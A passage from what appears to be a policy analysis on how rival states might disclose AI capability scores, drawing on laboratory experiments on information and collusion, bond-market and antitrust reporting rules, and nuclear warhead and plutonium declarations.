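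Their experiment had three versions, each meant to encourage one of these ways of learning. Huck and colleagues, working from an early draft, report that output was higher when players saw each rival's output and profit than when they saw only total output, but the difference was not significant. Competition was slightly weaker when players saw each rival's output but not its profit.

### Seeing what rivals do and seeing how well they do

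That small difference between output and profit data mattered. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) pooled 18 studies of simulated markets, with 1,339 participants, and 71 studies of public-goods games, with 5,565. In a public-goods game, each player receives money and decides how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. Everyone does best if all contribute, but each player gains by keeping the money.

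Players in both kinds of game cooperated less when they saw what each of the others had *earned*. In the shared-pot games, they contributed about 12 percentage points less of their money. In the market games, their score fell by 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is the best-reply outcome and 1 is full restraint. Seeing what each of the others had *chosen* tended to increase cooperation. For example, it raised contributions to the pot by about 6 percentage points.

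The harm from showing earnings also appeared in studies that weren't designed to test feedback, so it probably doesn't result from journals preferring striking findings. Showing the average or total of others' choices increased restraint in the full set of market studies, but not when Fiala and Suetens excluded the studies designed to test feedback, so this benefit is less certain.

Earnings data had no significant effect in the first round, before players had seen any. A first exchange of AI scores might therefore go smoothly, and governments might learn little from it about how later exchanges would go.

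A capability score is more like earnings than a choice because it shows how well a rival has done, though under a pacing agreement it also gives some evidence of how fast the rival has chosen to go. If the laboratory pattern holds for states, they would do better to disclose choices than scores. They could declare, for example, the size of their largest training run or the share of computing power they spend on safety. This would show whether a rival was holding back, without ranking states by capability.

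Fiala and Suetens left out two-player games, because when a player has only one rival, the average of "the others" is that rival's own figure. The United States and China would be in the same position. The averages in these experiments also hide which rival did what, while a national average hides the differences between one country's developers. The findings therefore apply more directly to an exchange among several states, or to AI companies that see each other's scores.

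Pairs also find restraint much easier than larger groups do. Huck and colleagues' review of earlier experiments found that collusion was frequent with two firms, rare with three and almost absent with four. More practice doesn't seem to help larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth conclude that "four remain many" even after 1,200 rounds. For AI, this favours a deal between two governments over one among many, although each government would still have to restrain several competing companies at home.

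### Noisy signals

In the experiments closest to banded disclosure, players get imprecise information about each other's choices. The experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports an experiment in which two players repeated this game, with a 90% chance of another round each time. Both players saw the same number instead of each other's choices. This number was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, with a random error added. The table shows the share of the gain from full cooperation that players achieved, next to the highest share that theory allows for self-interested players.

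| Size of the random error | Highest share in theory | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| Small (setting 1) | 95% | 77% |
| Medium (setting 4) | 49% | 70% |
| Large (setting 10) | 0% | 47% |
| No number shown at all | 0% | 27% |

Cooperation fell as the error grew, but it did not collapse where theory predicted it would. Some of the remaining cooperation was ordinary goodwill, because players who met only once still achieved 42%. When players received no news at all, those who played repeatedly did worse than those who met only once.

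A little noise may even help. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) reports a similar game with 206 people at New York University. Some learned exactly what their partner had done, while others received signals that were each wrong 10% of the time. In one noisy version, both players saw both signals. In the other, each player saw only the signal about their partner.

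| What players saw | Cooperation in the last four games |
|---|---|
| Partner's exact choice | 46% |
| Noisy signals, visible to both | 58% |
| Noisy signal about the partner only | 46% |

The difference between exact news and shared noisy signals was statistically significant, but the difference between the two noisy versions was not. Under either kind of noise, players who cooperated commonly overlooked a single bad signal. This was reasonable, because even when both players cooperated, at least one signal was wrong in 19% of rounds. Two players who stopped cooperating for good after the first bad signal would have achieved only 37% of the possible gain. With exact news, cooperative players typically retaliated after one defection.

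A state that issues a declaration knows what its rival has read, so declarations resemble the shared signals. Intelligence estimates resemble the private signal, because the state they describe doesn't know what its rival believes. Based on these results, modest and openly agreed vagueness should do little harm.

Bands would probably do worse than random errors of the same size. Players in these experiments could not predict which signals would be wrong, but a state that scores 171 knows that its reported band of "170 to 175" will stay the same if it gains almost 4 points. It can therefore choose a breach that the band will hide.

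### Late news, and the effect of talking

*A laboratory study of voluntary public goods provision* (Cason and Khan, 1999) tested delay directly in 17 sessions of a public-goods game. Some participants learned promptly what everyone else had contributed, while others learned only every six rounds. In some sessions, participants could also talk face to face.

In the experiment, getting news promptly did not lead players to contribute more when they could not talk to each other. Letting them talk raised contributions greatly, even when news came late. But a player who held back money in one round gained no advantage in the next, so the experiment does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which delay does harm through lasting leads. With only 17 sessions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of prompt news.

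Communication can reverse the effect of exact figures. In *Firm-specific information and explicit collusion in experimental oligopolies*, Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans (2016) confirmed that markets became very competitive when players saw individual data and could not communicate. When players could communicate, individual data made markets less competitive and cartels more stable. This is probably because players who have made promises use the figures to check whether others are keeping theirs, while players with no agreement use them to find someone to copy or beat.

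This is probably the most important laboratory result for AI declarations, because states would have to negotiate before exchanging scores. Exchanging scores under a pacing agreement could help states keep to it, but publishing the same scores without an agreement could make the race worse. The experiments would then match the race models, in which secrecy is also safest between hostile states with no agreement.

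Whether players can refuse to disclose also matters. In Kopányi and Kopányi-Peuker's (2015) *Endogenous information disclosure in experimental oligopolies*, players chose whether to share their data. Those who shared produced significantly less than those who did not, apparently to show that they wanted to collude. Players who chose not to share produced significantly more than players who never had the option. A voluntary scheme could show which states were willing to hold back, but a refusal might alarm rivals more than having no scheme. Individual data led to more attempts at collusion than aggregate data, but market outcomes did not differ significantly.

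### Danish concrete

The best-known field case involves ready-mixed concrete in Denmark, where producers had been giving customers confidential discounts. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped that buyers would compare them and bargain harder.

Huck and colleagues, citing Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), report that prices instead rose by 15% to 20% in less than a year. Albæk and colleagues found that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They favoured the explanation that firms could now see each other's discounts, which made undercutting less attractive. The Council later stopped publishing the prices, according to Huck and colleagues.

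This result differs from that of the Berlin experiment, where individual data made competition fiercer, possibly because the Council published prices, which firms choose, but not profits. Concrete is also expensive to transport, so each producer faces only a few local rivals and meets them year after year. Both conditions also favour restraint in laboratory experiments.

The case gives some reason to think that disclosing exact, individual figures could help arms control, because the firms appear to have restrained themselves without any treaty once each could see what the others were doing. But it is a single case with no control group. Concrete producers can also match a rival's discount within days of discovering it, while a state may need months or years to catch up with a rival's more capable AI system.

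### Capped and delayed figures in the bond market

TRACE, the American system for reporting bond trades, combines prompt disclosure with a cap and a delay. The American brokerage regulator now called FINRA introduced it for corporate bonds in July 2002. Before that, investors could rarely see what others had paid for a bond.

Dealers worried that the system would reveal when they needed to sell. Suppose a dealer buys $20 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund and needs to resell them. If other traders see the size of the purchase, they know the dealer is under pressure and can offer less. A dealer who expects this will pay the pension fund less or refuse the trade.

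TRACE therefore publishes prices promptly but hides the exact size of large trades. For investment-grade bonds, which carry a low risk of default, it shows any trade above $5 million only as more than $5 million. For riskier bonds the cap is $1 million. FINRA releases the full sizes later, at first after 18 months and more recently after six. The cap works like a single wide band at the top of a scale.

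Three studies measured what happened when TRACE began publishing trades:

- Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006) examined trades by insurance companies. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds that TRACE covered and by about 20% for those it did not.
- Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) compared bonds that became transparent with similar bonds that did not. Costs fell except on very large trades and in bonds that rarely traded, and trading volume did not rise.
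- Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013) followed the system as it expanded in phases. In the last phase, which covered mainly risky bonds, the daily spread of prices fell by about 25% and trading activity fell by about 41%.

Customers clearly gained from TRACE, the US system for publishing corporate bond trades, but trading in the riskiest bonds shrank even though TRACE hid the exact size of the largest trades. This fits dealers' warnings that they would hold fewer bonds if others could see their trades. States might react in the same way. A government that thinks a declaration would expose too much can stay out of the scheme, and capping the reported scores may not be enough to keep it in.

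None of the three studies isolates the effect of the cap or the delay, because both applied to every bond whose trades TRACE published. In 2019 FINRA proposed a pilot that would have tested different caps and delays for large trades, but it did not go ahead.

The delay also protects a dealer better than it would protect a state. A dealer usually sells a large position within days or weeks, after which its size no longer matters. Old AI scores stay useful to a rival for much longer.

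### What competition law counts as safe

American authorities once set numerical limits on how firms could exchange data about prices and wages. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" in which they would not normally challenge an exchange. Lawyers in other industries used it as a guide too. A survey qualified if:

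- a third party managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic;
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic by weight;
- nobody could work out what any one provider charged or paid.

The thresholds resemble those that statistical agencies use, but the authorities wanted them to stop competitors from seeing who was undercutting whom, because firms that can see this can collude. European policy has followed the same logic. According to Huck and colleagues, the European Commission allowed firms to publish aggregate industry data but objected to the "artificial transparency" of detailed figures for individual firms.

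A declaration that met the old American conditions would therefore be a poor basis for a pacing agreement, because those conditions were meant to remove the information that rivals need to police each other's restraint. They would protect a state's secrets reasonably well but make a breach hard to detect.

The protection also weakened when the Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data more valuable to competitors, which undermined the three-month rule. She also warned that exchanging data through an intermediary can harm competition as much as exchanging it directly.

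RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024, the Justice Department sued it for using confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use such data when it recommends rents. RealPage may still train its models on confidential data that is at least 12 months old, but the models may not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state, which is a form of aggregation.

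The required age is four times that in the old safety zone. But Mekki's objection to the three-month rule would apply to AI scores too, because a rival can estimate current scores from old ones and the trend, much as a pricing model can estimate current rents from old ones.

### From students and prices to states

Laboratory experiments can show that information causes a change in behaviour, because they hold everything else constant. This is hard to establish from the history of arms races, where openness, trust and military strength tend to change together. The experiments also include conditions that governments have never tried with AI, such as six rounds without news of rivals' results.

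The stakes in these experiments were tiny, however. The players in New York earned $33 on average and risked only a smaller payment. A government that fears attack might overlook fewer bad signals than a student does. It might also copy its rivals less, because its analysts can work out the consequences, or more, because its leaders have to explain to voters why another country is ahead.

Every firm in the Berlin experiment also had the same costs and customers, so the most profitable one differed from the others only in what it chose to do. But a state may lead in AI because it has more chips or better researchers, which a rival can't copy quickly. In that case, imitation would affect the choices that a trailing state can change quickly, such as how many safety tests it runs before deployment.

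Price data come from real firms, which have much more to lose than participants in experiments. The Danish and American authorities could require true figures because a buyer's invoice can confirm a price and a broker's records can confirm a trade. No authority can do that for two rival states, so the field evidence shows how rivals react to figures they believe, but does not show whether rival states would believe each other's scores.

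Inexpensive experiments could close some of these gaps. Researchers could have pairs of players compete over several rounds, with any lead carrying over to the next round, a shared risk of losing everything and a chance to talk. Some pairs would see exact scores, others score bands and others delayed scores. None of the market, public-goods or prisoner's dilemma experiments above combines these features.

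## Nuclear declarations that were rounded, capped or late

Several nuclear-armed states have declared rounded, capped or late figures for their plutonium or warheads, although no authority could force them to be truthful. The United States and Russia also gave each other far more detail than they gave the public. Most of these practices have since weakened or ended.

### Civil plutonium to the nearest 100 kilograms

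In late 1997, nine states adopted common guidelines for managing plutonium, a metal used in nuclear weapons and in some reactor fuel. They were Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, circulated the text as document INFCIRC/549.

Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), each government publishes yearly figures for the civil plutonium it held on 31 December. The form has separate lines for plutonium stored at reprocessing plants (which extract it from used fuel), in fuel manufacture, in finished fuel, and held elsewhere. The government rounds each figure to 100 kg and prints the previous year's figure beside it. Amounts below 50 kg are to be "reported as such". On a separate form,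 the government estimates the plutonium still inside used fuel to the nearest 1,000 kg. The scheme leaves out plutonium in military use, and China and Russia said they would include surplus military plutonium only after moving it to peaceful uses.

Rounding to the nearest 100 kg hides very little when the stock is large. It adds a typical error of 29 kg to each line (100/√12), or about 58 kg to the total of four lines. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the error could conceal material for about seven. But Russia declared 66.1 tonnes at the end of 2024, enough for more than 8,000, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The form also has no line for individual sites. This omission probably protects states more than the rounding does, because a thief or attacker would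 need to know where the plutonium is.

Precision matters more for a small stock, where an error of 40 kg is enough plutonium for five bombs. States have interpreted the rule for small amounts differently. Belgium reported some of its plutonium as "not zero, but less than 50 kg", Switzerland reported less than 2 kg, and China listed 40.9 kg in its last report.

Outsiders can sometimes break down rounded totals by using other countries' figures. Britain reported storing 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium at the end of 2024. Japan publishes its holdings there to the kilogram, 21.713 tonnes, and Italy owns another 1.58 tonnes. That leaves about 0.8 tonnes for all other foreign owners.

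China sent its last plutonium report in September 2017, and it covered the end of 2016 (IAEA, *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017)). By 2 March 2026, China had not submitted any of the next eight. The guidelines contain no penalty for missing a report and no way to demand one.

The United States has also missed reports. It had not submitted one for 2019, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2019 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to the IAEA* (2020), and it skipped the one for 2023. Its 2024 report supplied some of the missing 2023 figures, since the form includes figures for the previous year. Missing a single report therefore does little lasting harm if reporting resumes.

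Because reports sometimes arrive up to a year late, China's silence was ambiguous at first. By 2021 it was causing worry, as Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* describes. China was building breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use, and outsiders could not tell whether the plutonium was only for civil use. According to an analysis from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, plutonium was the bottleneck in China's warhead production, and its known stocks implied an eventual limit on its arsenal. Without new reports, other countries could no longer be sure that the limit still held.

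### British and French ceilings

A ceiling is a very wide band. "No more than 260 warheads" could mean 260, 225 or 180, although it does rule out 300.

In 2010 Britain announced that it would lower its ceiling from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s. It also published narrower limits. *Going Ballistic*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists them as 120 operational warheads in all, and 40 warheads and 8 missiles deployed on a submarine. Anyone could divide 40 by 8 and conclude that the missiles carried at most five warheads each on average.

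In March 2021 the UK government raised its warhead ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing figures for operational warheads, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. Its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* says that this ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and reduces the temptation to strike first. The Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, cited Russian investment in missile defences, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. This helps explain what the government chose to hide, because a country designing missile defences would want to know how many warheads one submarine could fire at it, which the old limits revealed and the overall ceiling does not.

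The prime minister said that the new limit of 260 "is a ceiling; it is not a target", as Salisbury CND, a local disarmament group, records. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the British stockpile at 225 at the beginning of 2026 and conclude that the promised cut to 180 apparently never happened. The ceiling of "no more than 225" had concealed this, because stockpiles of 180 and 225 both comply with it.

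An outside estimate of 120 deployed British warheads matches the operational limit that Britain abandoned in 2021. Outsiders can keep using an old figure for some time, but they become less likely to notice a change.

France used to give its total as "less than 300" (Barone, 2026, *More warheads, less transparency*). Outside estimates were around 290, so this ceiling was much closer to the likely number than Britain's is. On 2 March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the arsenal and said, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal" (quoted in Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*).

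France no longer publishes a maximum number of warheads, whereas Britain still does, though it has raised the figure to 260. A rival planning for the worst can use 260 for Britain but has to estimate France's limit from other evidence, such as its finances. In *France Seeks to Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*, the Polish institute PISM expects France to add several dozen warheads rather than several hundred, partly because the existing force already takes about 13% of annual defence spending and the French parliament has had trouble passing a budget.

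### American stockpile totals, months or years late

The United States has published exact totals, but at irregular intervals and with no agreed delay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the number of warheads at the end of every fiscal year from 1962 to 2023. In the years after 2010, each new figure needed a separate decision to declassify it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*.

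The table shows how long some of the figures took to appear.

| Date counted | Warheads | Date published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 | May 2010 | 7 months |
| September 2017 | 3,822 | March 2018 | 6 months |
| September 2018 | 3,785 | October 2021 | 3 years |
| September 2019 | 3,805 | October 2021 | 2 years |
| September 2020 | 3,750 | October 2021 | 1 year |
| September 2021 | 3,713 | July 2024 | 2 years 10 months |
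| September 2022 | 3,768 | July 2024 | 1 year 10 months |
| September 2023 | 3,748 | July 2024 | 10 months |

The long delays began in April 2019, when the Defense Department declined to declassify the 2018 total for the US nuclear stockpile (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*). The Biden administration published the missing years' totals in October 2021, then rejected requests for newer figures until 2024. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the September 2023 total for its estimate of about 3,700 warheads in February 2026.

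These delays hid little from anyone following the subject. The Federation's estimate was 40 warheads below the 2023 total, an error of 1% (Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*). That estimate could draw on earlier official totals. Estimating was harder before the 2010 disclosure, which followed a long period without a current official figure. Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* found that an estimate from February 2009 was 87 warheads off the official 5,113, or 1.7%.

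Outside estimates were much less accurate for retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which the stockpile total excludes. The Federation had estimated 1,336, but the government disclosed about 2,000.

The delays hid small increases. The October 2021 release showed that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests that a new low-yield warhead may explain the rise. An increase of 55 in the year to September 2022 became public in July 2024. The Federation attributes recent fluctuations to warheads moving in and out of the stockpile for maintenance, so prompt disclosure might have alarmed a rival for no reason.

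Even a sealed commitment, like the cryptographic escrow proposed for North Korea's nuclear sites, would not have prevented the government from putting off publication.

### New START's two levels of detail

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

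The two governments exchanged detailed data every six months, counted as of 1 March and 1 September. In between, they notified each other of changes, usually within five days. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Kristensen and colleagues count 328 inspections and 25,017 notifications before the treaty's suspension, or nearly six notifications a day.

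The public saw much less. Air & Space Forces Magazine, reporting on one of the six-monthly releases, could give only Russia's totals of 498 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,512 warheads. The United States chose to release more detail on its own forces, including how many missiles and bombers of each type it had deployed.

This arrangement kept details from third countries but gave them all to the main rival, so it is no evidence that two rivals would accept vague reports from each other. When Washington and Moscow wanted to verify a numerical limit, they exchanged exact figures and checked them.

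Even the exact figures counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, which was a somewhat artificial rule. The United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads for 1 March 2023. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 1,670 strategic warheads for 2026, which is higher mainly because they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases. The gap does not imply that anyone cheated, and it misled neither government, because both knew the rule.

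Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data, and last published its totals that May. In its compliance report for 2024, the United States judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Under the treaty's normal procedures, the United States would have had a Russian figure and a chance to check it through inspections.

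In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one more year, without verification. The United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Russian foreign ministry said neither side was still bound by the treaty's obligations or by "symmetrical declarations" connected with it (The Republic).

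At the Shenzhen gathering of 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi discussed military AI and, with Putin, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable. No data exchange has replaced the one that ended in 2023.

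### Whether secrecy caused the suspicion

The Federation of American Scientists argues that excessive nuclear secrecy creates mistrust and encourages states to plan for the worst. This is plausible, but its case for the 2024 release gives no example of a rival changing its plans because an American total was missing. In most of the cases in this section, suspicion existed before the figures were rounded, capped or delayed.

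Britain blamed a worsening security environment when it cut back its disclosures. The government had an interest in blaming others, but *Note on Nuclear Weapon Announcements in the United Kingdom’s Integrated Review* (2021), published by Pugwash, an international group that campaigns for disarmament, also treats the decision as a symptom of deteriorating relations. Russia stopped exchanging New START data during a war. France stopped publishing its total as it prepared to enlarge its arsenal in response to a more dangerous world.

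China is the best case for the opposite view. Its plutonium reports ended in 2017, and foreign worry about its breeder reactors grew afterward. But China was also expanding its nuclear forces, and researchers found large new fields of missile silos in satellite images. The silos would have worried other countries even if the plutonium reports had continued. The expansion may explain both why the reports stopped and much of the suspicion, although the lack of reports made it harder to judge how far the expansion could go.

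Outsiders tolerated the rounding in China's plutonium reports for almost twenty years, but were troubled when the reports stopped. None of these records shows a crisis over a figure that was only rounded or capped.

A rival has some reason to be suspicious when a state suddenly stops reporting. Britain and France announced larger arsenals or higher ceilings along with their new secrecy, and China's arsenal grew after its reports ended. But a state can also stop reporting without a large buildup. When the United States refused to publish its 2018 total, its stockpile was about to rise by only 20 warheads, and it was smaller again a year later. For AI, a government withholding an embarrassingly low score might look just like one hiding a breakthrough.

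States tended to disclose less when relations worsened, which is when a rival most needs reassurance, and all voluntary declarations share this weakness. The American releases of 2021 and 2024 are exceptions, since relations with both Russia and China were poor at the time. The data exchanges under New START stopped even though the treaty was legally binding. This pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the same information becomes more dangerous to share as the risk of conflict rises.

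### What satellites and inspectors could add

Vague nuclear declarations did little damage largely because nuclear forces leave physical traces. Kristensen and colleagues combine government documents, budgets and news reports with commercial satellite images, which show construction at military sites and the types of missile, ship or aircraft at a base. Similar methods helped researchers find China's silo fields without any declaration from Beijing. Another article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation uses satellite images to assess China's plutonium holdings.

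These methods work best for large objects. A silo may be empty, and a missile can carry one warhead or several. In 2022 the US Defense Department projected that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the projection depends on how many silos China builds, how many warheads each missile carries and how much plutonium and uranium it produces for weapons. Analysts can count silos fairly well from satellite images. Resumed plutonium reports would only partly help them estimate production for weapons, because the reports cover civil stocks.

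Inspections could establish how many warheads a particular missile carried, which satellites could not. The doubt about Russia's compliance in 2024 concerned that kind of detail. It was limited to a possible small excess over 1,550 warheads, because a large build-up would probably have been visible in other ways. Declarations, satellites and inspections each narrowed the range of what a rival might be hiding, so reassurance did not depend entirely on any single figure.

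An internal AI model's capability has no such outward sign. Satellite images can show a data centre but not a model's score, and two models trained with similar amounts of computing power can score very differently. Rival states would therefore have to rely much more on a vague AI declaration than they did on a vague warhead count.

### Why old warhead counts stay useful

From 2017 to 2023, the American stockpile changed by an average of 37 warheads a year, or 1%. A rival using a three-year-old total would have been wrong by an average of only 46 warheads, because the rises and falls partly cancelled out.

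Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in 2026 Russia has about 4,400 stockpiled warheads and the United States about 3,700, a gap of about 700. A typical year's change in the American total was about one-twentieth of that gap. Frontier AI scores, by contrast, have been rising by about 14 points a year, nearly three times the 5.2-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in September 2026.

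Warhead totals have sometimes changed quickly. In the year to September 2007, the American stockpile fell 27%, from 7,853 to 5,709, but the government did not disclose this until 2010. Because the change was a reduction, the delay may have lost the United States some goodwill but could not have left a rival exposed. A three-year delay would have been more dangerous in the early 1960s, when it would have hidden the whole increase of 5,599 warheads, or 22%, between 1962 and 1965.

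The number of *deployed* warheads can also change quickly, because both countries keep large reserves. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) says that without limits, they could field hundreds more within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. For these faster-changing forces, New START required exact data, notifications within days and inspections. Rounded and late figures were common only for stocks that normally took years to change. AI scores are more like deployed forces, because one new model can raise a country's best score by several points on the day it is finished.

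Rounding is also easier to interpret for warheads and plutonium than for AI scores. An increase from 200 to 210 warheads adds the same number as an increase from 210 to 220, and a rounding error of 50 kg is a known amount of plutonium. Equal increases in an AI score may not be equal gains in capability.

A small error in a warhead count usually makes no strategic difference. Two states with thousands of warheads can each retaliate after an attack, whether the other has 3,700 or 3,800. Errors matter more for small arsenals, which may be why Britain and France were so careful about what they revealed. In a decisive AI race, an error of a few points in a capability score could change what a rival does.

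Chips and data centres are more like warheads than capability scores are, because governments can count them and large sites take a long time to build. A rounded total of a country's AI chips, published six months late, would probably reassure a rival more than a capability score rounded and delayed in the same way, even though it would reveal less about what the best model could do.
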